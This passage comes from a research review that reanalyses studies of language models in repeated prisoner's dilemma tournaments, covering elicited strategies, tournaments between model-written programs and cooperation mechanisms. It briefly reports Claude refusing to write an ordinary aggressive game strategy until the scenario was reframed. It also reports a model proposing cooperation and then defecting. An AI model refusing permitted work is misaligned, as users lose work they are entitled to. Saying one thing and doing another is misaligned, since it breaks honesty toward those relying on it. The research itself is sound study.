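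All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperates straight after being exploited. They differ most after exploiting the other player. Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, GPT-4o and Gemini keep defecting, and GPT-5 is split.

The strategy labels are less precise than the counts. Gemini cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection, which is closer to grim trigger's 0% than to win-stay lose-shift's 100%. Pal and colleagues label it grim trigger in a second experiment, where it gave nearly the same five answers, including the same 42%.

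Fifty repetitions also provide less information than they seem to, because the researchers used settings that make models answer as predictably as possible. Fifty identical replies to an identical prompt are therefore close to a single observation. The published intervals, such as 93 to 100% for a count of 50, apply only to repeats of the same prompt, not to changes in its wording.

Those changes can be large. The second experiment added one sentence to the prompt, saying that the interaction ends with a given probability after each round. Llama had been the most forgiving of the five models, but when that probability was 1%, its counts of 13, 49 and 28 after a defection all fell to 0, which made its strategy grim trigger.

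Raising the stopping probability from 1% to 50% made GPT-5 less likely to return to cooperation and Gemini less likely to open with it. Claude gave the same answers throughout. GPT-4o's results are uncertain because the supplement contains two different sets of counts. At 1%, the data table shows GPT-4o cooperating 17 times in 50 after mutual defection, while the strategy estimates use 41. Gemini's counts also differ between the two sets, but both show it becoming less likely to open with cooperation.

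The models did respond to the difference between one round and several. When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 8 times in 50, and Llama cooperated all 50 times.

### Nash equilibria, partners and rivals

With all five probabilities in hand, a researcher can work out how a strategy would do against opponents it has never met. Pal and colleagues use three standard classes:

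- A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself.
- A partner is a Nash equilibrium that also cooperates fully with a copy of itself.
- A rival never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is.

Always defect is a Nash equilibrium and a rival, but not a partner. A theorem makes it possible to test a strategy against every possible opponent by checking only the 32 memory-one strategies whose five probabilities are all 0 or 1.

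The next table gives the results for an endless match and for one with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, which lasts 100 rounds on average. For the second case, the last column shows the share of a million random memory-one opponents that earn more against the strategy than the strategy earns against itself.

| Model | Endless match | 100 rounds on average | Random opponents that earn more |
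|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Partner | None of the three | 2.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partner | None of the three | Under 0.01% |
| GPT-4o | Partner and rival | Partner | None |
| GPT-5 | Partner | None of the three | 0.82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Partner | Partner | None |

Claude's place in the first column depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. Always defect alternates between earning 5 points when Forgiver cooperates and 1 when Forgiver retaliates. That averages exactly 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation, so the exploiter gains nothing in an endless match, though it would if the temptation payoff were even 5.01.

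In a match that can end, the exploiter also benefits from collecting its 5 points first. Its average rises to 3.01 with a 1% stopping probability and to 3.67 with 50%. At 1%, Forgiver earns only about half a point per round against the exploiter. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Llama's does not, because it cooperates only 56% of the time after mutual defection, although it is more forgiving right after being exploited. A player who always defects against Llama earns about 2.7 points per round.

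Pal and colleagues note that these classes occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of memory-one strategies, but that the models still produced strategies in them. Partners are rare mainly because they must cooperate with certainty after mutual cooperation. A model set to always give its most probable answer can easily do that, which makes the result less surprising.

### Calculating a match from ten numbers

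Five probabilities define a memory-one strategy, and two such strategies are enough to calculate how a match between them would go on average. Every round has one of four outcomes, and a transition matrix lists the probability of each outcome given the outcome of the previous round. Since the players choose independently, each entry is one player's probability multiplied by the other's, with CD for one player counted as DC for the other.

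Here is the matrix for Gemini against GPT-4o, with Gemini's move listed first. Each row is the outcome of one round, and each column is the outcome of the next.

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After DC | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
| After DD | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o always cooperates in the first round and Gemini does so 82% of the time, so the match starts at CC with probability 0.82 and at DC with probability 0.18. A match that starts at CC stays there, so both players earn 3 points in every round.

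A match that starts at DC never returns to mutual cooperation, because GPT-4o defects in every round after being exploited. Gemini usually defects too, but cooperates after 42% of the rounds in which both defected. If s is the long-run share of rounds in which Gemini cooperates alone, then s = 0.42 × (1 − s), which gives s = 0.296. In the remaining 70.4% of rounds, both defect. Gemini therefore earns 0.70 points per round, and GPT-4o earns 5 × 0.296 + 0.704 = 2.18.

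Weighting the two kinds of match by their probabilities gives the pairing's long-run averages:

- Gemini earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 2.59 points per round and cooperates in 87% of rounds.
- GPT-4o earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.18 = 2.85 points per round and cooperates in 82% of rounds.

Pal and colleagues report the same 2.59 and 2.85. They calculate the payoffs for a match with stopping probability w, using this formula:

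points per round = w × v × (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹ × g

v holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, M is the transition matrix, I is the identity matrix and g lists the player's payoffs. The formula sums the expected payoffs of all rounds, giving later rounds less weight because the match may end before reaching them. With w = 0.01, the result barely differs from the long-run average.

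In each match between the two, either both players cooperate from beginning to end or GPT-4o never cooperates after the first round, so these averages don't describe any single match.

### The calculated tournaments

Pal and colleagues calculated round-robins for 15 sets of answers, once with self-play and once without. The sets come from the original prompt, a version that adds the instruction "Play like a pro", the four stopping probabilities and nine other payoff matrices. In those nine matrices, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points, and defecting earns a player x points more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, with x running from 1 to 9.

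According to the main text, Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments with self-play and 11 without, and it always finished in the top three. The tables in the supplement do not support this. With self-play, they put Claude first in seven tournaments, two of them ties, and last in two. The last column below comes from removing the self-play scores from the same tables.

| Answers used | Claude's rank with self-play | First with self-play | First without self-play |
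|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| "Play like a pro" | 1 | Claude | Claude |
| Stopping probability 1% | 1 (tied) | Claude, GPT-5 | Claude, GPT-5 |
| Stopping probability 10% | 1 | Claude | Claude |
| Stopping probability 20% | 3 (tied) | Llama | Gemini |
| Stopping probability 50% | 5 | Gemini | Gemini |
| x = 1, 2 or 5 | 1 | Claude | Claude |
| x = 3 | 1 (tied) | All five | All five |
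| x = 4 | 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| x = 6 or 7 | 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini |
| x = 8 | 3 | Gemini | Gemini |
| x = 9 | 5 | Gemini | Gemini |

Claude's strategy does well when matches are long and the gain from defecting is small. When the gain is larger, Gemini opens with defection more often and exploits Claude's attempts to cooperate again. At x = 9, Gemini scores 13.6 points per round against Claude's 5.0. The paper's conclusion that Forgiver succeeds "in the world of LLMs" therefore holds for only part of the tested range.

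Some of the wins are also tiny. With the original prompt, GPT-5 beats Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. Every pairing without Gemini ends in full cooperation and exactly 3 points each, so the other four models' ranks depend entirely on how they recover from Gemini's occasional opening defection. If Gemini had answered "cooperate" 50 times instead of 41, all five would have tied, as happened at x = 3.

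### The direct matches

The researchers also had the models play each other, with the full history in the prompt. Each model played one ten-round match against every other model and one against itself. The researchers ran all 15 matches twice, once with a prompt saying that the interaction would last at least ten rounds and once with a prompt saying that it would last exactly ten.

When the models did not know when a match would end, all five cooperated in every round of every match, so all 25 cells of the cooperation matrix are 1.0. When the end was announced, only GPT-5 defected, and only in round ten, so every cell in its row is 0.9 and the rest are still 1.0. GPT-5 beat each of the other four models by 32 points to 27 and drew 28 to 28 with its copy.

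Pal and colleagues correctly describe the first result as consistent with the elicited answers, but it tests only two of the five probabilities, those for the first round and for the round after mutual cooperation, because the other three situations never arose in the 15 matches. Even the opening moves are a weak test. Gemini cooperated in all 12 of its openings across the two sets, and a model that opens with cooperation 82% of the time would do that about 9% of the time.

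A matrix full of cooperation therefore cannot distinguish always cooperate from tit-for-tat or grim trigger. At x = 3, every cell of the payoff matrix is exactly 10, even though Llama's strategy is close to always cooperate and GPT-4o's is close to grim trigger. Llama cooperated in 30 of 50 answers after being exploited and in all 50 after mutual defection, while GPT-4o's counts were 0 and 2.

Neither more matches of the same kind nor a better algorithm for sorting the models would solve this problem. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge it in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They compare each ten-round record with four textbook strategies and note whether one, several or none of them fit. A record of unbroken cooperation fits three of the four.

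In the experiments behind *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants tried to work out the strategy behind records of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection.

### Making defection happen

One way to observe the missing responses is to add noise that sometimes flips a player's chosen move. If the models played by their elicited probabilities, a single flipped move would be enough to distinguish all five in self-play. Two copies of GPT-4o would never cooperate with each other again. Two copies of GPT-5 would take about three rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, two copies of Llama about four, and two copies of Gemini about ten.

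Two copies of Claude would take turns defecting until another mistake broke the cycle, just as two tit-for-tat players would. Forgiver cooperates more than tit-for-tat only after both players have defected, which never happens in this cycle.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses noise in this way. The researchers know which move each agent intended, so they can separate its decisions from accidental moves. An agent with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections when the players could not exchange messages, and after 22% when they could. The 95% intervals, 5 to 14% and 18 to 27%, do not overlap.

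GPT-4 became more forgiving in experiments by Akata and colleagues when it was told that mistakes were possible. A tournament that adds noise to measure forgiveness, and tells the models about it, may therefore record more forgiveness than the models would show in an ordinary match.

Researchers can instead make an opponent defect at a chosen point in the match. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) does this in a market game where two agents each pick a number, and a high number reduces the other's profit. In round six, the program raised the opponent's number to 5.625, and the agent answered with 5.0, the number both would choose if they simply competed. In round seven, the program lowered the opponent's number to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75, the best level for the two together. A single demonstration doesn't give a forgiveness rate, but repeating the test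 many times in a prisoner's dilemma would.

Fixed opponents are the most common remedy. Affonso describes his 13 opponents as a controlled stimulus that is identical for every model. Their rules are identical, but most of them react to what the model does, so their moves can differ from model to model. A planted defection after five rounds of mutual cooperation puts every model in the same position, provided they have all cooperated until then.

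### Whether an isolated answer predicts play

Romero and Rosokha (2023) trace strategy elicitation in experiments with people to work by Reinhard Selten in 1967, and contrast it with inferring strategies from recorded choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants for their strategies and found that statistical methods could recover them reasonably well from round-by-round play. An earlier working paper by Dal Bó and Frechette, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, reports that asking for strategies had a negligible effect on how people behaved.

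The people in these studies chose a complete strategy, which then determined their moves. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) does more to keep this similar to round-by-round play. Its participants first practise playing round by round, and later watch their chosen strategies play out on screen. Pal and colleagues assemble a strategy from separate calls rather than asking the model for one, and each call shows the model one round of a match it has not played.

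Their own memory-two experiment shows why this matters. A memory-two strategy depends on the last two rounds, so it needs 16 conditional probabilities, one for each possible pair of outcomes (*Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, 2024). Pal and colleagues had to ask 21 questions to cover these and the first two rounds. If the models really played memory-one strategies, the earlier of the two rounds would make no difference.

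The round before the latest one made a large difference for every model except GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model cooperated, out of 50, when the latest round was the same but the one before it differed.

| Model and latest round | Latest round only | Before it: CC | Before it: CD | Before it: DC | Before it: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude after DC | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude after DD | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
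| Gemini after DD | 21 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 after CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| Llama after CD | 13 | 38 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these answers make sense as ways of keeping track of who has exploited whom. GPT-5 accepts being exploited if it exploited the other player in the round before, since each has then exploited the other. Claude resumes cooperation after defecting on a cooperator only if that defection was retaliation.

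The extra round of history also changes how well a strategy does. With one round of history, Claude cooperates every second round against a player who always defects, so the defector averages 3 points. With two rounds, Claude cooperates only every third round, and the defector's average falls to 2.33. When the stopping probability is tiny, Claude's memory-two strategy counts as a partner, while its memory-one strategy would narrowly fail to qualify.

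The same answers make Claude worse at recovering from mistakes. After one accidental defection, two copies would never return to mutual cooperation with either set of answers, but they would average 2.5 points each per round with the one-round answers and only 1.75 with the two-round answers.

Longer histories can matter even more. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt included. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when the prompt showed two rounds and 20.6% when it showed 80. Llama 3.3 70B stayed cooperative at every history length. Replacing the real history with invented cooperation, while keeping the prompt equally long, restored much of the lost cooperation across the study's games. Old defections in the history seem to reduce cooperation,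 and a prompt that shows only the latest round leaves them out.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 played against an opponent that always defected. Llama 2 kept defecting when given only the last ten rounds, but drifted back to full cooperation when given the whole match. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way however much history they were given.

Pal and colleagues' direct matches contain another example. The last round of a match with an announced end has the same incentives as a single game. Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 single games, yet both cooperated in the tenth and last round of every match. The nine earlier rounds of cooperation, or the different wording of the prompt, reversed their choices.

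Asking about every possible history is impractical. A ten-round match has 349,525 histories a player might have to respond to, and collecting 50 answers to each would take more than 17 million calls per model. Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 calls in their whole study. A researcher could instead take the full record of a real match, change one cooperative move to a defection, and ask for the next move 50 times. That would test the response to defection with the same kind of prompt the models see when they play.

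## Tournaments between programs written by language models

A researcher can ask language models for whole strategies instead of one move at a time, turn those strategies into computer programs and let the programs play each other. Willis, Du and colleagues did this with two models in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

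In both studies, programs written to be aggressive usually did worse than the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models are cooperative, because an aggressive program can fail by being too hostile. The results are also precise only for the particular programs that played, and another batch from the same model could behave differently.

### From a description to a tournament

Willis and colleagues studied ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and told it to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, which they call its attitude. They used three styles of prompt:

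- Default describes the game in the language of game theory.
- Refine takes the Default answer, asks the model to criticise it, and then asks for a rewrite.
- Prose describes a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. Only afterwards does the model adapt its plan to the game.

Every model wrote 75 strategies in each style, 25 for each of the three attitudes. ChatGPT-4o then converted all the descriptions, including Claude's, into Python. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a Prose scenario in which academics chose whether to share their findings. It stopped refusing when the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

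The 75 programs in each set played all-against-all matches of 1,000 rounds. In a noisy condition, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. Willis and colleagues report no matches between ChatGPT-4o's programs and Claude's, so the results form a small matrix for each model that compares attitudes rather than models. The next table shows the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o's Default programs without noise.

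| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

The cooperative and neutral programs get similar scores because most of them open with cooperation and then play roughly tit-for-tat. Aggressive programs typically open with defection. They outscore their opponents within a match but earn less than the other programs earn among themselves.

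### Selection among the attitudes

Willis and colleagues model competition between the attitudes with a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. It starts with 12 players, each with one attitude, and repeats three steps:

1. Every player plays every other player. For each match, a player picks one of its attitude's 25 programs at random.
2. The simulation copies one player, with a probability proportional to that player's total points.
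3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.

Each run stops when all 12 players have the same attitude. An attitude that dies out cannot return, so no run settles on a mixture. The researchers report how often each attitude wins. If all attitudes scored equally, each would win a share of runs equal to its starting share of players. An attitude that starts with four of the 12 players would win 33% of runs, and one that starts with eight would win 67%.

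The payoffs above show why the starting numbers matter. With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player expects 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8 points per round, summed over its 11 matches, while each of the other players expects 27.1. The next copy therefore comes from the aggressive group 29.6% of the time, rather than the 33.3% that equal scores would give, and this disadvantage accumulates over many steps. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, all players expect 21.4 points, so selection initially favours no attitude. In the simulations, aggression won 14% of runs from the equal start and 66% from the aggressive majority.

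The table below gives these two percentages for all six models, without noise. The older models had 100 runs per condition and the newer ones 500.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 / 66 | 19 / 49 | 13 / 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 22 | 4 / 28 | 12 / 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 36 | 16 / 50 | 14 / 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 12 | 23 / 59 | 5 / 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 | 21 / 56 | 24 / 65 |
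| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 36 | 27 / 62 | 19 / 60 |

Aggressive programs never won more often than their baseline of 33 or 67%. Noise raised their share of wins from the equal start in all 18 combinations of model and style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs coped especially badly with noise. It reduced what the cooperative Default programs earned with each other from 2.99 to 2.07 points per round, while the Prose programs fell only from 2.64 to 2.51.

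In the hardest condition, with noise and an aggressive majority, the newer models' aggressive programs won 52% to 77% of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that two of the 12 combinations exceeded the 67% baseline, but the results table shows three: Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose (77%) and Refine (73%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose (70%).

### What changed with the newer models

In the Default style, aggression won less often with the newer models. Its share of wins from an aggressive majority fell from 66% to 22% between ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 36% to 12% between the two Claude models. The other two styles show no consistent change.

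Zúñiga Bolívar reads the OpenAI result as a stronger cooperative bias. The behaviour of the aggressive Default programs suggests a different explanation.

| Model | Cooperation with cooperative programs | Points against cooperative programs | Points against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26% | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 1.89 | 1.00 |
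| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 2.40 | 1.99 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs almost always defect. Their opponents retaliate, and both sides score about 1 point per round. These programs therefore lose because the newer model made them more hostile, not because it became more cooperative. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the mildest aggressive programs, and they won more often than those of the other three new models.

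A high share of aggressive wins is alarming only if the winning programs defect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive Default programs earn 1.00 point per round with each other. With Refine, its aggressive programs win more often, but they earn 2.43 points with each other, much closer to the 3 points of full cooperation.

The 30% cooperation rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is misleading for another reason. When its aggressive and cooperative programs met, each cooperated in about 30% of rounds and earned 1.89 points. Those figures are possible only if they almost never cooperated in the same round. In about 60% of rounds only one player cooperated, and in the rest both defected. When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, they take turns cooperating, so many of Claude's aggressive programs may play the suspicious version.

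In Zúñiga Bolívar's main result, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. However, it often led the neutral attitude by only a point or two, and only three of the ten leads are clearly larger than chance could produce in 500 runs. Since cooperative and neutral programs usually play alike, the count shows little except that aggression did not win.

By the figures above, prompt style matters more to the outcome than the company behind the model, which the paper calls the strongest correlate. For the four newer models starting from an aggressive majority, style accounts for 54% of the variance in aggressive wins and the choice of model for 25%. From the equal start, style accounts for 39% and the choice of model for 33%.

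### Cheap matches and readable strategies

Running a match between existing programs costs almost nothing. Seventy-five programs form 2,775 pairs, and playing 20 matches of 1,000 rounds per pair takes 111 million moves. Buying those moves from language models would cost about $260,000 at the average price per choice in Affonso's tournament. Generating 1,800 strategies cost $39.90 in *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar's follow-up study of four Chinese models.

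Researchers can also test programs in situations that might never arise in play. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used games for larger groups and told models to be either selfish or collective. They ran each program through all 5,461 histories it could face in a seven-round game with three opponents, which would be impractical with a live model.

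This exhaustive test showed that models interpret the same instruction differently. In a game where players pay into a shared pot, "collective" programs written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated in 39% of cases, compared with 68% for those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67% for those by GPT-5.4 Mini.

A user can also read a program before letting it act, and language models can help. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but running the program is a safer way to answer a question this simple.

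### Whether the program plays as the model would

Willis and colleagues chose programs partly because earlier research had found that language models play badly when they choose one move at a time, for example by failing to detect that an opponent is copying their moves. A program doesn't lose track of the score or forget an early defection. It may therefore play better than the model that wrote it, which helps anyone looking for a good strategy but makes the model's own move-by-move play harder to predict.

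A model may also plan one thing and do another. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models exchanged messages between rounds of a repeated dilemma. In one match, Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. The study quotes other exchanges in which players kept their word, so these examples don't show how often plans and actions differ. A researcher could measure that by having a model write a program and then play live against the same opponents, but neither Willis and colleagues nor Zúñiga Bolívar did so.

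Prompting the models to adopt an attitude makes the comparison even harder. The aggressive programs show how a model interprets aggression, and only the neutral ones come close to showing what it would do without such an instruction.

### Errors in the conversion to code

The program may also differ from the description it came from, and code that runs can still contain logical errors. In the 2025 study, the researchers repaired bugs by hand when the intended behaviour was clear and otherwise generated a new strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar's extension replaced any strategy whose code would not run, which may favour strategies that are easy to program.

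The extension also had each company's own model convert its strategies, so a difference between companies could come from their models' coding ability. *Not a Monolith* used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert the strategies of all four Chinese models. It presents this as a departure from the original study, but Willis and colleagues had already used a single converter.

Zúñiga Bolívar tested how much the converter matters by having DeepSeek V4 reconvert eight of the 75 strategies in each set and then rerunning the selection process. The most successful attitude changed in five of the 12 combinations, always between cooperative and neutral, and the share of aggressive wins changed by at most 4 percentage points.

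This test cannot isolate the effect of conversion. Many cooperative and neutral results were so close that rerunning the same programs could have changed the winner. Because about nine in ten programs stayed the same, converting all of them again might also have had a larger effect on aggression.

### Twenty-five programs, however many rounds they play

Suppose that 15 of a model's 25 aggressive programs always defect. The 95% interval for the long-run share of the model's aggressive programs that always defect is then 41 to 77%. Playing another million rounds would not narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 25 programs.

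Repeating the Moran process doesn't help either, since the payoffs largely determine its results. Let rᵢ be a non-aggressive player's expected points divided by an aggressive player's when i of the 12 players are aggressive. If cooperative and neutral players count as one kind, the chance that aggression wins from k players is approximately:

(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rₖ₋₁) ÷ (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₁₁)

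With the published payoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default programs, this gives 1.7% from the equal start and 12.7% from the aggressive-majority start. The 500 simulated runs gave 2% and 12%.

In the extension's significance tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14% of aggressive wins differs from GPT-5.4 Mini's 2% by 7.24 standard errors. With 5,000 runs instead of 500, the same percentages would differ by about 23 standard errors, even with no new programs. The test therefore shows that these two sets of programs differ, but not that new sets from the same models would. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions apply only to the programs tested.

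The choice of programs can change which attitude is most successful. The first version of the extension mistakenly used 21 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's Prose programs and seven of its Refine programs instead of 75 of each. With complete new sets, the most successful attitude in the Refine style changed from neutral to cooperative.

Even 25 programs may contain less information than 25 distinct programs would. In *Not a Monolith*, for each attitude, all 25 of Qwen3-Max's Default programs had cooperation rates in the same tenth of the scale. They may be nearly the same program written 25 times. If so, a small change to the prompt could alter all of them together.

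The group-game study by Willis, Zhao and colleagues reduces both problems. For each game, it has 512 programs per model and attitude, split equally among four synonyms for the attitude, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". Programs from different models also play each other. Zúñiga Bolívar's published programs could likewise be entered in one prisoner's dilemma tournament with little extra work, which would produce the matrix of models that these studies lack.

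## Six models in every pairing, with and without mechanisms that support cooperation

Most tournaments compare models under one set of rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested the same six models under different rules. The models cooperated about 10% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and about 84% of the time when they could first agree on a binding contract.

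The rules clearly changed how much the models cooperated. The study's ranking of the models is less certain, because it depends on the game, the rules and the method used to turn payoffs into a ranking.

### The entrants, the games and the matches

The entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All of them have successors.

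The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt called the options A0 and A1, did not name the game, and told each model to maximise its own total points. Each model answered with a percentage for each option, and the program drew its move at random using those percentages.

There were three other games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and slightly undercutting the other seller pays.
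- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

Every combination of models played three times under every set of rules, except where partners changed each round. The published total of 8,586 decisions per model is consistent with 21 pairings in the prisoner's dilemma (15 in cross-play and six in self-play), or 63 matches per condition. Tewolde and colleagues accept that results for single pairings may not be significant, and base their conclusions on averages over many pairings.

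The payoffs make it possible to calculate the field's cooperation rate. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the opponent 2, so:

player's points = 1 − player's cooperation rate + 2 × opponent's cooperation rate

The average score across all players is 1 plus the cooperation rate, so an average of 1.77 points means that they cooperated 77% of the time.

### Four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues use "mechanism" for a change to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They tested four.

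Under **repetition**, the same two players meet repeatedly, as in the tournaments described earlier. The models were told that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and they saw the last three rounds. The program always played 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. The first five rounds therefore count for about 70% of the result, and no match scores higher because it happened to run long.

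**Reputation.** Players get a randomly chosen partner each round and see that partner's recent record, so a player who defects in one round may have a new partner in the next who knows about it. In a longer version, the record also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what those players' own earlier partners had done.

**Mediation.** A player can let a third-party mediator choose its move. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 2 points. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player, who earns the same as by defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates.

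**Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their moves. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points instead of 0. Cooperation then earns 2 points and defection earns 1, whatever the other player does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, the players voted, and the program broke ties at random. A contract took effect only if every player also signed it.

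Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation among selfish players if repeated play is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if players see the longer record without a cutoff. But universal defection is also stable under every mechanism. The experiment tests whether the models find the cooperative outcome.

### Cooperation under each set of rules

Scores in the table run from 0, when everyone defects, to 100, when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is also the cooperation rate in per cent.

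| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 58.7 |
| Reputation, short record | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32.1 |
| Reputation, long record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 22.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 69.5 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80.1 |

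Without a mechanism, most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. The others nearly always defected, including Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning. This counts against the idea that reasoning alone makes models uncooperative.

GPT-4o sometimes worked out that defection was the better choice and still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". The answer format may have encouraged this by asking for percentages. When Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single letter, it defected in all 50 single-round games.

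Contracts have the highest average, but almost all of their advantage over repetition comes from the traveller's dilemma and public goods. Repetition did better in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two are 7 points apart, and that gap depends on the settings. When Tewolde and colleagues reran repetition with four other combinations of history length and continuation probability, cooperation was between 84 and 86% in all four. Repetition may therefore work as well as a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

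The models mostly cited self-interest in their written reasons, both for defecting and for cooperating under a mechanism. This fits the instruction to maximise their own points. The results show what models do when they pursue that goal, and are weaker evidence of what they would do without it.

Mediation and contracts also need only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the opponent did. Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate. GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points under mediation, while every other entrant earned at least 1.75.

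### Why changing partners reduced cooperation

When partners changed every round, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% to 41% with the short record and 36% with the long one. The gap held across all five combinations of settings, where cooperation was at least 77% under repetition and at most 54% under either version of reputation.

The claim that a longer record does more harm than good is less well supported. The short record did better in all four games under the main settings, but in the prisoner's dilemma the long record did better under two of the five combinations.

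Under reputation, the models defected between 80 and 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. A few defectors can therefore cause a lot of damage, because a player who punishes one gets a defection on its own record, and the short version does not show its next partner why. The long version does, but the models made little use of it. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

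In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract is easier to use because it states the new incentives outright, while players must interpret a record. The players also had no agreed norm for deciding which defections were justified. He adds that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a reputation system with such a norm might do much better.

### Three rankings from one payoff matrix

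A payoff matrix records how many points each model earns against every other. Tewolde and colleagues use it to rank the models in three ways. In an invented example with three models, A returns cooperation, B exploits any model it can, and C nearly always cooperates.

| Points per round | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
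| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |

The simplest ranking uses the average payoff, with every opponent counting equally. B comes first because of the 3 points it earns against C.

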